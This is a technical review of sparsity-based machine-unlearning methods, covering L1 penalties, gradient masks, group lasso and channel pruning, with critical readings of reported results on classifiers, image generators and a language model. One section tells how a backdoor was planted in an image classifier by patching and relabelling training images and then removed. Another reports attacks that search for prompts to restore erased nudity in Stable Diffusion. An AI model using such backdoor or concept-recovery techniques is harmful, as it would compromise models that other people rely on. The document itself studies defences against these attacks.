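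These results are far more consistent than those for random images, partly because of how a classifier is built. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If no retained photograph shows a ship, every loss gradient that reaches the ship score pushes it down, while the penalty shrinks the weights that feed it. Forget error reaches 100% as soon as the ship score is never the highest. That can happen even if the earlier layers detect hulls and masts as well as before, so a forget error of 100% is compatible with suppression. Pushing down the ship score doesn't work for random forgetting, because the network must still recognise other ships.

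The method also depends on the retain set lacking the feature. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants a CIFAR-100 network to forget people but supplies only the classes "boy" and "girl" as the forget set. Photographs of men and women then stay in the retain set. They found that unlearning methods did not make the network fully forget such images. L1-sparse unlearning is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it trains only on the retain set, and training on the remaining photographs of people preserves the weights used to recognise them.

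### Removing a backdoor, and helping a network learn new tasks

A weight penalty should work well against a backdoor, because the backdoor's trigger never appears in clean data. Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to 10% of the training images and changing their labels to a chosen wrong class. The trained network assigned every image with the patch to that class and otherwise behaved normally. They then used the altered training images as the forget set and reported that l1-sparse unlearning effectively removed the backdoor while largely preserving normal accuracy.

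The experiment assumes that the developer has already found the doctored images. If some remained in the retain set, fine-tuning would keep reinforcing the response to the patch and preserve the weights that the penalty is meant to remove. The test also measures only how often the trigger works, so it can't rule out that the response was suppressed rather than removed.

Unlearning can also be used to improve accuracy. Some ImageNet classes make a network less useful as a starting point for other tasks, and earlier researchers had removed them by retraining. Jia and colleagues instead used the penalty to remove 100, 200 or 300 such classes from ResNet-18. They froze the network's inner layers, trained a new last layer on each of two other datasets, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the retraining method.

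| New task | No classes removed | 300 removed by retraining | 300 removed with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 85.70 | 86.32 | 86.26 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 46.55 | 47.31 | 47.37 |

Fine-tuning with the penalty matched retraining in about half the time, taking 26 minutes instead of 55 for OxfordPets. Both methods improved accuracy by less than one point, and the table gives no measure of random variation. The improvement must come from the inner layers, because they stayed frozen while the new last layer trained. But a slightly better starting point for pets and scenes is not evidence that the inner layers can no longer recognise the removed classes.

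### Pruning before fine-tuning

The penalty developed from a simpler method that Jia and colleagues call "prune first, then unlearn". Pruning sets chosen weights to zero and holds them there with a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed. The developer prunes the original network and then applies an ordinary unlearning method to the remaining weights. When Jia and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights of ResNet-18 and used plain fine-tuning to unlearn a CIFAR-10 class, the forget error rose from 22.53% without pruning to 73.64%, while test accuracy stayed at 94.3%. One plausible reason is that a pruned network has little spare capacity, so training on the retain set must change weights that the network also used for the forget set.

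That rise of 51 points is the largest they report. The same treatment added 40 points on SVHN and 31 on CIFAR-100, but only 8 for ResNet-50 and 7 for VGG-16, both on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where they pruned 83% of the weights to preserve accuracy, it added 11. For random forgetting on CIFAR-10, forget error moved from 6.83% to 5.97%, a little closer to its target. Pruning also helped the other methods forget a class, though it reduced retain accuracy in one case. With gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, forget error rose from 93.08% to 98.09%, but retain accuracy fell from 92.60% to 87.74%.

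L1-sparse unlearning does better than this on the CIFAR-10 class, with a forget error of 100%, and needs no separate pruning stage. Jia and colleagues list a single running time for each method on both the full and the pruned network, so the times evidently exclude the pruning itself and understate this advantage.

The pruning method matters as much as the number of weights removed. Jia and colleagues compared three procedures at 75% and 95% sparsity. SynFlow chooses the mask before training and uses no data. One-shot magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights of the trained network all at once. Iterative magnitude pruning alternates between training and pruning several times. Plain fine-tuning made the network forget more after SynFlow or one-shot pruning than it did without pruning, and one-shot pruning generally came closer to the retrained model. Iterative pruning gave the best test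 accuracy but did not help with forgetting, and its forgetting scores got worse as the network became sparser. Their explanation is that each round of iterative pruning trains on all the data, including the forget set, so the surviving weights suit the forget set too.

Pruning may have the opposite effect in language models. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that existing unlearning methods work substantially worse on pruned models. These methods rely on updating all the weights, but the mask prevents them from changing the pruned ones. The paper covers models pruned for efficiency and different unlearning methods, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, the result makes it risky to apply the advice "prune first" from small image classifiers to language models.

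### What the error bound covers

Jia and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sparsity should help. They measure the unlearning error $e$ as the distance between the weights of the unlearned network and those of the retrained one, and derive the approximate bound

$$e(m) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(t-1)\,\big\|m\odot(w_t-w_{\text{init}})\big\|_2\;\sigma(m).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $t$ is the number of training steps, and $w_{\text{init}}$ and $w_t$ are the weights at the start and end of the original training. The mask $m$ has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight pruned, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, so only the kept weights count towards the distance. The last factor, $\sigma(m)$, is the largest curvature of the loss among the kept weights.

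The derivation extends earlier work on unpruned networks and follows training step by step. If every gradient were computed at the starting weights, the final weights would be the starting weights minus the step size $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients, one for each example. Adding back the forgotten example's term would then remove its influence exactly. In a real run, earlier steps change the weights at which later gradients are computed, so the forgotten example also affected what the network learned from every later example. Gradient ascent doesn't remove these indirect effects. Each one involves the step size twice, once for the change in weights caused by the earlier example and once for the later step it altered, which explains the factor $\eta^2$. The derivation drops all terms with higher powers of $\eta$.

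Pruning shortens the distance in the bound because fewer weights contribute to it. If all weights had moved equally far in training, pruning 95% of them would cut the distance to $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%, of its former value. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, and those have often moved the farthest. Jia and colleagues say the error clearly falls as sparsity rises, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because a pruned network may have to move its remaining weights farther to fit the data.

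Even a smaller bound would not prove a smaller error, because the bound could fall from 10 to 5 while the error rises from 1 to 3. The result also concerns gradient ascent on a single training example, while the experiments mostly remove thousands of images at once, and neither plain fine-tuning nor l1-sparse unlearning is gradient ascent. The result assumes a mask fixed in advance, and the error is the distance between the unlearned network and one retrained with the same mask. If the forget set helped to choose the mask, that influence is present in both networks and the error does not include it.

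None of this covers l1-sparse unlearning. That method has no fixed mask, and without a final hard threshold it leaves nearly all weights slightly different from zero, so there is no $m$ to put into the formula. Jia and colleagues list the lack of a provable guarantee as a limitation. Ding and colleagues' theorem on deleting forget-only weights is closer to what the penalty does, but it applies to linear regression and assumes the developer already knows which weights to delete.

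### Traces of deleted data in the pattern of zeros

The failure of iterative pruning suggests that the mask itself may contain information about the forget set. Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, and that people who withdraw their data have a right to have its influence on the mask removed too. They trained one ResNet-18 on all the data and another without 5% of it, then pruned 60% of the weights in each. Only about 58% of the pruned positions were the same. Ordinary unlearning can't correct this difference, because it updates the surviving weights and leaves the pruned ones at zero.

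The overlap is weak evidence, however. If two masks each remove 60% of the weights independently at random, then on average each will remove 60% of the weights that the other removes. If overlap means the share of pruned positions in common, 58% is therefore no better than chance. It would be just as consistent with masks that depend mostly on random details of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Isolating the effect of the deleted data would require comparing this overlap with that of two networks trained on identical data with different random seeds.

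Xiao and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training images from a pruned ResNet-18, and then from versions whose mask they had revised after deleting data. To revise the mask, they give the pruned weights new random values, run an unlearning method on the full network, and restore the pruned weights that have grown largest. They repeat this before pruning the network to its original sparsity. After they deleted 20% of the data and revised the mask, the similarity between the reconstructed and real images fell from 0.44 to 0.38. But the procedure changes both the mask and the surviving weights, so either change could explain the drop.

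How well the revision works depends on the unlearning method it uses. A statistical distance, on which 0 means identical, compares the revised network with one retrained and pruned again without the deleted data. At 95% sparsity, the distance was 21.79 before revision. It fell to 15.09 with a method that adds noise according to how much each weight matters, and stayed at 21.79 with gradient ascent.

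L1-sparse unlearning avoids part of this problem because it selects which weights to shrink while training only on the retain set. But it starts from weights that the forget set helped to shape. Its usual settings move the weights only a short distance, so those that end up near zero are largely those that the original training had left small. The pattern of near-zero weights may therefore retain information about the forget set. Xiao and colleagues studied only pruned networks, so their results do not show how much of that information, if any, an attacker could recover after fine-tuning with an L1 penalty.

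## Penalising the change to the weights

An unlearning method that penalises changes to the weights also needs a loss term that makes the network forget the feature, because the penalty only limits which weights can change.

### A loss that pushes the feature out

One such term comes from gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the ascent has no natural stopping point. When Fan and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove a CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, the network misclassified 99.91% of the forget set, but its accuracy on the retain set fell to 38.92%.

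Random labelling is gentler. The developer gives each forget image a wrong label, so that a ship might become a frog, and trains the network to predict it. In the same test the forget error was 89.33% and retain accuracy stayed at 99.92%. SalUn, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, combines random labels with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L(w) = L_f(w) + \alpha L_r(w),$$

where $L_f$ is the loss on the forget set measured against the random labels, $L_r$ is the retain loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

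### Selecting the weights with a mask

SalUn first decides which weights may move. It computes the gradient $g$ of the ordinary classification loss on the forget set, with the correct labels, at the original weights $w_0$. A large gradient for a weight means that a slight change to it would noticeably alter the network's performance on those images. A hard threshold $\tau$ turns the gradients into a mask:

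$$m_i = 1 \text{ if } |g_i| \ge \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Fan and colleagues usually set $\tau$ to the median, which leaves half the weights free to change. Training then runs for ten epochs on the relabelled forget set and the retain set together, with each step multiplied by the mask:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla L(w)\big).$$

Weights with a zero in the mask keep exactly their original values. The mask does not reflect whether a weight also matters for the retain set, so the retain loss has to protect shared weights.

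The same mask can be used with other forgetting methods, though the benefit varies. In tests on forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the mask reduced the average gap to the retrained model from 7.15 points to 1.15 for random labelling, from 3.78 to 2.37 for plain fine-tuning, and only from 4.12 to 4.06 for gradient ascent.

### Replacing the mask with an L1 penalty

Fan and colleagues also tested a version called SalUn-soft, which has no mask and minimises

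$$L_f(w) + \alpha L_r(w) + \gamma\|w-w_0\|_1.$$

Each step is an ordinary gradient step on the first two terms, followed by soft-thresholding of the distance from $w_0$ by $\eta\gamma$.

The first step shows that the two versions are closely related. Every weight starts at a distance of zero from its original value. The gradient step moves weight $i$ by $\eta$ times its gradient, and thresholding cancels the move unless the gradient is larger than $\gamma$ in size. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.2, a weight with a gradient of 0.5 moves by $0.05 - 0.02 = 0.03$, and a weight with a gradient of 0.1 does not move. A mask with a threshold of 0.2 would select the same weights but let the first one move by the full 0.05.

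SalUn fixes its mask before training, using only the forget set. The L1 penalty instead acts at every training step on the gradient of the whole loss, including the retain term, so a weight can start to change late in training or return to exactly its original value.

Fan and colleagues found that the penalty worked best when its strength decayed linearly during training. The threshold decays with it, so smaller and smaller gradients can move weights away from $w_0$, and the final edit may not be sparse. They suggest that SalUn-soft forgets less well because its edit is not strictly sparse, but they do not report how many weights it changed.

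The penalty is also awkward to optimise, because fine-tuning starts at zero change, where the penalty has a corner. When Li and colleagues tested an L1 change penalty, ordinary gradient training handled the corner badly, and a proximal method gave poor results, presumably because it lacked momentum. They ended up using a smoothed penalty, which no longer holds weights at exactly their old values, and some instability remained. Their L2 version gave better accuracy on the new tasks.

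### The two versions on image classifiers

Fan and colleagues compared the mask and the L1 penalty on random forgetting in several networks. The table uses the same measures as the table for l1-sparse unlearning.

| Test | Method | Forget error | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 10% forgotten | Retrained | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
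| | Mask | 2.85 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |
| | L1 penalty | 4.19 | 99.74 | 93.44 | 19.49 | 2.19 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 50% forgotten | Retrained | 7.91 | 100.00 | 91.72 | 19.29 | 0 |
| | Mask | 7.75 | 94.28 | 89.29 | 16.99 | 2.65 |
| | L1 penalty | 3.41 | 99.62 | 91.82 | 31.50 | 4.30 |
| VGG-16, 10% forgotten | Retrained | 5.98 | 99.99 | 93.06 | 10.36 | 0 |
| | Mask | 3.89 | 98.74 | 91.62 | 9.96 | 1.29 |
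| | L1 penalty | 5.24 | 99.70 | 92.26 | 12.31 | 0.94 |
| Swin Transformer, 10% forgotten | Retrained | 20.84 | 99.99 | 77.99 | 28.33 | 0 |
| | Mask | 19.03 | 86.27 | 78.74 | 28.35 | 4.07 |
| | L1 penalty | 12.04 | 98.14 | 79.43 | 30.78 | 3.64 |

Their full results cover 25 such tests, across five combinations of network and dataset, with between 10% and 50% of the images to be forgotten. The mask came closer to the retrained model in 18 tests and the L1 penalty in seven. The L1 penalty came closer in all five tests on VGG-16, although Fan and colleagues write that it does not outperform the mask in practice.

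The L1 version had higher retain accuracy than the mask in 24 of the 25 tests. It also had lower forget error in 15, including every test on CIFAR-100 and on the Swin Transformer. On the Swin Transformer with 10% forgotten, the mask nearly matched the retrained model's forget error but lost almost 14 points of retain accuracy. The L1 version lost only 2 points, but its forget error was almost 9 points below the retrained model's. Its average gap was therefore smaller because it did less damage to retain accuracy, even though it forgot less.

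The average can also hide a fault in the mask version. Fan and colleagues report in their abstract a 0.2% gap from retraining on CIFAR-10. That figure matches the difference in forget error when half the images are removed (7.75% against 7.91%). In the same test, retain accuracy was 5.7 points below the retrained model's.

The L1 version's membership scores on ResNet-18 are too high. In the 50% test, it scores 31.50, compared with 19.29 for the retrained model. Random labels probably make the network unusually unsure of the forgotten images.

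When the task was to forget a whole class, neither version improved on l1-sparse unlearning, which does not train on the forget set. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, l1-sparse unlearning and the mask each had an average gap of 0.56, while the L1 change penalty had an average gap of 1.29 and a forget error of 97.13%. A loss on the forget set helps when the examples to forget are chosen at random. On Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are somewhat larger, the retrained model's forget error was 36.40%, and SalUn with its mask came closer to that (27.78%) than l1-sparse unlearning did (15.19%).

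### Removing concepts from image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Researchers call the features they try to remove from these models "concepts". A concept can be an object, an artistic style or nudity, for example. Fan and colleagues tested only the masked version of SalUn on image generators, so there is no direct comparison with SalUn-soft on these models. Instead of a random label, SalUn uses a mismatched concept, training the network to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to another one.

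They removed each of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion in turn. On average, a separate classifier failed to find the removed class in 99.82% of the images generated from prompts for it. The choice of weights mattered, because a random mask sometimes produced pure noise for the removed class and degraded pictures of other things.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested an L1 change penalty on image generators in combination with other unlearning methods. The study handled removal requests one after another, removing 12 styles or 12 objects, mainly with a method that trains the model to draw a harmless substitute. Without a penalty, the model soon lost unrelated concepts, and after 12 requests it no longer produced meaningful images. Its weights had moved much farther from their original values than when the same method removed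 all the concepts together.

Adding an L1 or L2 penalty on the change reduced this drift and preserved more of the other concepts. In the tests on removing celebrities, it did so without reducing forgetting. But other ways of limiting the change worked better. Averaging separately edited copies of the model preserved the most among the general-purpose methods, and Lee and colleagues recommend combining selective fine-tuning with gradient projection. Selective fine-tuning updates only the weights that matter most to the unlearning loss. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would alter closely related concepts. An L1 penalty cannot identify that part because it treats all weights alike.

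### Sparse changes for new languages

Researchers fine-tuned models through sparse weight changes before they used the method for unlearning. In *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) added abilities to multilingual language models, such as a new language or the task of labelling parts of speech. They stored each ability as a sparse vector of weight changes, so that a developer could add a language vector and a task vector to the same original model.

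Their procedure has two phases. The first fine-tunes all the weights and ranks them by how far they moved, $|w_i - w_{0,i}|$. The developer then resets the model to its original weights and fine-tunes it again, with only the $K$ weights that had moved the most free to change. For languages, $K$ was about 7.6 million, or 4.3% of the weights in the model mBERT. Both phases of the language training included an L1 change penalty,

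$$J(w) = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i |w_i - w_{0,i}|, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

If $N$ is the number of weights, roughly 177 million for mBERT, the penalty's strength per weight is about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, nearly a million times weaker than in l1-sparse unlearning. The sparsity therefore comes from freezing the other 95.7% of the weights, and the penalty can have contributed little.

Ansell and colleagues found that sparse changes combined better than dense ones, because two sparse changes are less likely to alter the same weights. They also found that the size of a change is an unreliable guide to its importance. At first, most of the selected weights came from the word embedding matrix, apparently because it is close to the output, and performance suffered. The selection worked well only after they froze the output copy of that matrix.

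### Selecting the weights again at every step

SalUn selects weights once, using the original model's gradients, but these gradients change during fine-tuning. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) therefore recomputes the mask after every update. Its method, TRuST, edits the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that connect the text prompt to the image.

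At each step, the model generates an image of the unwanted concept, and a separate model, CLIP, scores how well the image matches the prompt. TRuST uses gradients to measure how strongly each weight affects this score, and updates only the weights whose gradient is more than two standard deviations above the average. Mansi and colleagues call these "concept neurons", although they define each one as a single weight.

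One version of the method adds a sparsity penalty proportional to the number of selected weights. This resembles an L0 penalty on influence, not an L1 penalty, and does not measure how far any weight has moved. Like any L0 penalty, the count has no useful gradient, so it is unclear from the formula alone how the penalty drives the edit. A second loss term preserves other concepts. The other version of the method penalises the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights.

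To test robustness, Mansi and colleagues removed nudity from the model and then used five attacks that search for prompts to bring it back. The table covers the version with the count penalty and gives the percentage of attack prompts that produced an image flagged by a nudity detector.

| Attack | Attacker uses the edited model | Original model | TRuST |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | No | 17.9 | 0.11 |
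| Ring-A-Bell | No | 83.5 | 0.83 |
| MMA-Diffusion | No | 96.8 | 6.2 |
| P4D | Yes | 98.9 | 0.27 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Yes | 79.7 | 1.18 |

These rates are far lower than those for SalUn, against which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 32% of the time. Image quality for ordinary prompts hardly changed. Suspiciously, though, the attacks with full access to the edited model did worse than MMA-Diffusion, which had no access to it. An attacker with full access could also run MMA-Diffusion, so such an attacker would succeed at least 6.2% of the time. The rates also vary within the paper. In a later test of the same version at full numerical precision, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4.9% of the time.

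In that later test, storing the weights at 16-bit precision did not bring nudity back. Mansi and colleagues also retrained the edited model on 349 nude photographs for 30 steps, and the share of flagged images rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. This is encouraging but weak evidence of erasure, because the removal took about 100 steps and an attacker could easily retrain for more than 30. They also did not compare the edited model with one that had never learned the concept.

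### Side effects and incomplete removal

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to keep the change small. If $d = w - w_0$ is the change, a second-order approximation of the retain loss around the original weights gives

$$|L_r(w)-L_r(w_0)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla L_r(w_0)\|_2\,\|d\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|d\|_2^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures at $w_0$. The L2 norm of a vector is never larger than its L1 norm, so an L1 change penalty also limits this bound. But the bound concerns only the retained abilities, and the smallest possible change, zero, leaves the feature untouched.

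How much a penalty hinders forgetting depends on how the network stores the feature. Suppose one feature depends on a single weight, whose gradient in the forgetting loss is 1, and another depends on 100 weights with gradients of 0.1 each. The gradient has the same L2 norm in both cases, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. An L1 penalty of strength 0.2 on the change to the weights lets the single weight move, but it holds the 100 weights in place because each of their gradients is smaller than 0.2. The second feature is therefore not removed at all.

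Real concepts can be spread out in this way. When Mansi and colleagues switched off the 14 concept neurons they had identified for dogs, the model still drew dogs. Switching off 23 neurons for Van Gogh's style removed the style but also damaged unrelated pictures.

The size of SalUn's mask has a similar effect to the strength of a penalty. Fan and colleagues tried to remove airplanes from a small image generator with different shares of its weights frozen. Freezing 10% removed the airplanes but reduced the quality of other images, while the model still drew airplanes with 90% frozen. In their tests on classifiers, the best share to freeze was higher for larger forget sets.

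TRuST is less restricted by a small mask because it keeps choosing new weights. Raising its threshold from one standard deviation to three reduced the number of concept neurons from 34 to 7 and increased the training needed from 70 steps to 300, but removal still succeeded. The finished edit may therefore change many more weights than the mask includes at any one step. Removing Van Gogh's style with TRuST lowered a score for the style's presence from 0.883 to 0.183, but also lowered the score for the other things the prompts asked for from 0.933 to 0.817. Most of the second drop involved flowers, trees and similar subjects, which Van Gogh often painted.

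Good performance on the retain set can mean that an edit did too little. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that one variant of a localised method preserved the network's other abilities but failed to make it forget, and attributes the preserved performance to the weakness of the edit.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) combines a mask with a more direct safeguard. It gathers gradients from 16 batches of data the model should still handle well, and removes those directions from the forgetting update before applying the mask. The mask can partly undo this protection. If a retained ability depends on the sum of two weights, an update of (1, −1) leaves the ability unchanged, but masking the second weight turns the update into (1, 0), which changes the sum.

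The trade-off need not be gradual. Lee and colleagues moved the weights of an image generator in a straight line from their original values to their edited ones. For many concepts, a classifier recognised the target in nearly 100% of the images over most of the path, then abruptly in almost none. A change penalty that is slightly too strong could therefore stop an edit just before this drop, with no visible forgetting. Weakening the penalty slightly could make the concept vanish from the images while leaving the weights close to values that still produce it.

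## Penalising whole neurons, modules and connections

An L1 penalty on individual weights, or on their changes, leaves zeros scattered across the network, and a neuron that loses half its incoming weights can still work with the rest. A group penalty treats all the weights of a neuron or larger unit as one block, so fine-tuning either keeps the block or sets all of it to zero.

### How the penalty clears a whole unit

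Put the weights of each neuron in a group $g$ that holds its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. The group penalty, which statisticians call the group lasso, is the sum of the groups' L2 norms:

$$R(w) = \sum_g \|w_g\|_2 = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}.$$

With one weight per group, this is the ordinary L1 norm. With larger groups, it is an L1 penalty on their lengths, and the proximal step shortens whole groups. If an ordinary gradient step produces the values $w'_g$, the new values are

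$$w_g = \max\!\left(1-\frac{\eta\gamma}{\|w'_g\|_2},\;0\right) w'_g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the penalty strength. A group shorter than $\eta\gamma$ goes to zero. A longer one loses that much length, and its weights keep their proportions.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a neuron has weights 3 and 0.4. Its weight vector has length 3.03, so the group penalty shrinks both weights by about a third, to 2.01 and 0.27. A penalty on individual weights with the same threshold would leave 2 and 0. If the neuron's weights are 0.3 and 0.4, the length is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the group penalty sets both weights to zero.

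The slope of the penalty explains why weights reach zero in whole groups. For one weight in a non-zero group, the slope is $\gamma w_i/\|w_g\|_2$. The slope approaches zero as that weight alone shrinks, much as it does under an L2 penalty, so single weights in a surviving neuron rarely end at zero. If all the weights in the group shrink in proportion, the slope stays constant, so the whole group can reach zero.

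Grouping also changes how a change penalty affects a feature that depends on many weights. In the earlier example, an L1 change penalty of strength 0.2 held 100 weights in place because each had a gradient of only 0.1. If the 100 weights form one group, their joint gradient has length 1, so a group penalty of the same strength lets them all move. The group penalty would still block changes to a feature spread thinly over many groups.

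The formula assumes that no weight belongs to two groups, but a weight connecting two hidden neurons does, so the formula is only approximate for networks with such weights. Ordinary gradient training overshoots zero here, as it does with an L1 penalty on single weights, and researchers usually finish by deleting the least important units.

### Removing one of two learned skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used a group penalty to remove one skill from a small network while keeping another. The network takes six control bits and 18 task bits as input, with three task bits assigned to each control bit. When one control bit is on, the network must classify the number of ones among that bit's three task bits as odd or even. When three control bits are on, it must do the same for all nine of their task bits together.

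The training data contained two "skill trees". One covered control bits 0, 1 and 2, first individually and then together, and the other covered bits 3, 4 and 5 in the same way. Michaud and colleagues wanted to keep the nine-bit skill from the first tree and remove the one from the second.

The task suits a relearning test because combined skills are very hard to learn on their own. In a larger version, where the combined skill needed 16 task bits, 27 of 40 networks learned it when the training data also included the simple skills. None of 40 learned it from combined examples alone, even after two billion of them. So if a pruned network regains a combined skill after brief training, it must have kept part of that skill.

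They first tried pruning without a penalty. They measured how much switching off each neuron changed the loss on the wanted skill, then deleted neurons, starting with those that affected it least. The wanted skill soon deteriorated, but 1,000 steps of training on it repaired the damage even after much heavier pruning. They pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the wanted skill. In many networks, they could then also recover some of the unwanted skill.

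The outcome varied greatly across five random seeds and five network widths. Some networks kept the two skills separate enough for pruning alone to remove the unwanted one beyond recovery. In others, some neurons mattered to skills from both trees.

Michaud and colleagues then trained an unpruned network for 10,000 steps on the wanted skill alone, with a group penalty of strength 0.001. When they pruned this network, they could delete more neurons than before without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

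This is better evidence of erasure than a high forget error, since the skill failed to return under training. The cause is less certain, because the penalised network had also received 10,000 extra steps on the wanted skill, and Michaud and colleagues report no run with the same training and no penalty. Plain fine-tuning tends to leave unneeded weights alone, so the penalty was probably the main cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. They publish curves for pruning without the penalty for all 25 networks, but curves with the penalty for only one, so it is hard to judge how far the penalty's success also depends on the seed.

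### From the toy task to a language model

The same group penalty was less useful on more realistic tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Michaud and colleagues shrank a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons to classify only even digits. They deleted a neuron whenever the length of its weight vector fell below 0.05, and removed the penalty once few enough neurons remained. The method could produce very small networks that reached 97% accuracy, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

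They then tried to remove everything from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, except its ability to predict Python code. Without the penalty, deleting even a small share of neurons raised the loss quickly. After 70,000 steps of training on Python with the penalty, the loss started slightly higher but rose more slowly as neurons were deleted.

But Michaud and colleagues judged it more efficient overall to prune the original model directly and then train it on Python, which quickly regained the lost performance. Each run with the penalty took three days on one GPU, and the pruned model still needed recovery training.

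It also mattered little which parts they deleted. In one test they removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Removing the parts that seemed least important for Python at first gave a better model than removing parts at random. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, the first model matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and the random one had reached 1.301.

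Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores identify. The result is partly due to inaccurate scores. To save computation, they estimated each part's importance from gradients. These estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effect of deletion for neurons, on a logarithmic scale, but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so the "targeted" pruning of those dimensions was close to random.

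*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) found much clearer differences between neurons without using a penalty. The method divided each neuron's average activation on code by its average activation on general text, then deleted the neurons with the highest ratios, 2% at a time. In OPT-6.7B, another Meta model, this reduced accuracy by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text. A milder edit reduced accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

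The two results are compatible. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the damage immediately after deletion, and Michaud and colleagues also found that targeted pruning beat random pruning until recovery training closed the gap. A neuron may matter to a skill when it is deleted, even if the remaining neurons can soon learn to replace it. This is a reason to retest a model pruned for unlearning after some retraining.

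Neither the MNIST nor the Llama experiment shows that a group penalty removes unwanted skills from a realistic network. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned networks only on the skills they wanted to keep, which they list as a limitation. The network trained on even digits might still have been able to recognise odd ones with a little help, and the Python model might have retained knowledge of history.

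### Deleting channels that serve the forget set

A developer who wants a smaller network anyway can combine pruning with unlearning. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, do this by deleting whole channels, the image-network counterpart of neurons. For each group of weights they compute a sensitivity score, which is the length of a gradient on the forget set divided by the length of the gradient on the retain set. A high score marks a group that matters more for the forget set. Training then shrinks each group with a penalty proportional to

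$$\sum_g S'_g\,\|w_g\|_2^2,$$

where $S'_g$ is the rescaled score. (The full penalty also gives weights of low importance a larger factor.)

The square makes this an L2 penalty rather than a group lasso, so it shrinks groups without setting them to zero. The next stage produces the zeros by deleting a fixed share of the channels, giving priority to those with small weights and high scores. The last stage trains the smaller network to recover its accuracy while applying gradient ascent to the forget set.

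Tai and colleagues removed half the channels of ResNet-18 and compared the result with a network they had retrained without the forget set and then pruned. The table covers random forgetting on CIFAR-10. The average gap is the mean distance between the two networks in forget error, retain accuracy and test accuracy, and the output distance measures how much their predicted probabilities differ.

| Share forgotten | Method | Forget error | Test accuracy | Average gap | Output distance | Seconds |
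|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained, then pruned | 6.03 | 93.74 | 0 | 0 | 2,215 |
| | Pruned, no unlearning step | 5.15 | 94.15 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 984 |
| | L1-sparse unlearning, then pruned | 11.03 | 88.85 | 5.03 | 0.27 | 813 |
| | PruneForget | 6.01 | 93.73 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 998 |
| 50% | Retrained, then pruned | 7.60 | 92.20 | 0 | 0 | 1,518 |
| | Pruned, no unlearning step | 6.06 | 93.01 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 556 |
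| | L1-sparse unlearning, then pruned | 12.55 | 87.16 | 4.48 | 0.34 | 478 |
| | PruneForget | 7.44 | 92.22 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 594 |

PruneForget nearly matches the reference's accuracies, but so does ordinary pruning with no unlearning step. When the task was to forget one class, ordinary pruning reached a forget error of 100%, which would hardly be possible if its training stages had included the forget set. Those stages last 200 epochs in total, compared with about ten for l1-sparse unlearning, so long training on the retain set probably causes most of the forgetting. PruneForget is also slightly farther from the reference than ordinary pruning in output distance.

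The sensitivity score seems to help. When Tai and colleagues gave every group the same score in the 50% test, the average gap was 0.73, and random scores gave 1.09. But they also tuned how often the method trains on the forget set, and chose the setting with the smallest average gap to the retrained reference. That setting gave a gap of 0.06, while another in the same search gave 0.70. A developer without a retrained model could not choose the setting this way. Tai and colleagues left out membership inference because they consider it unreliable, so the evidence for PruneForget on classifiers consists of accuracies and predicted probabilities.

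### Leaving whole modules unchanged

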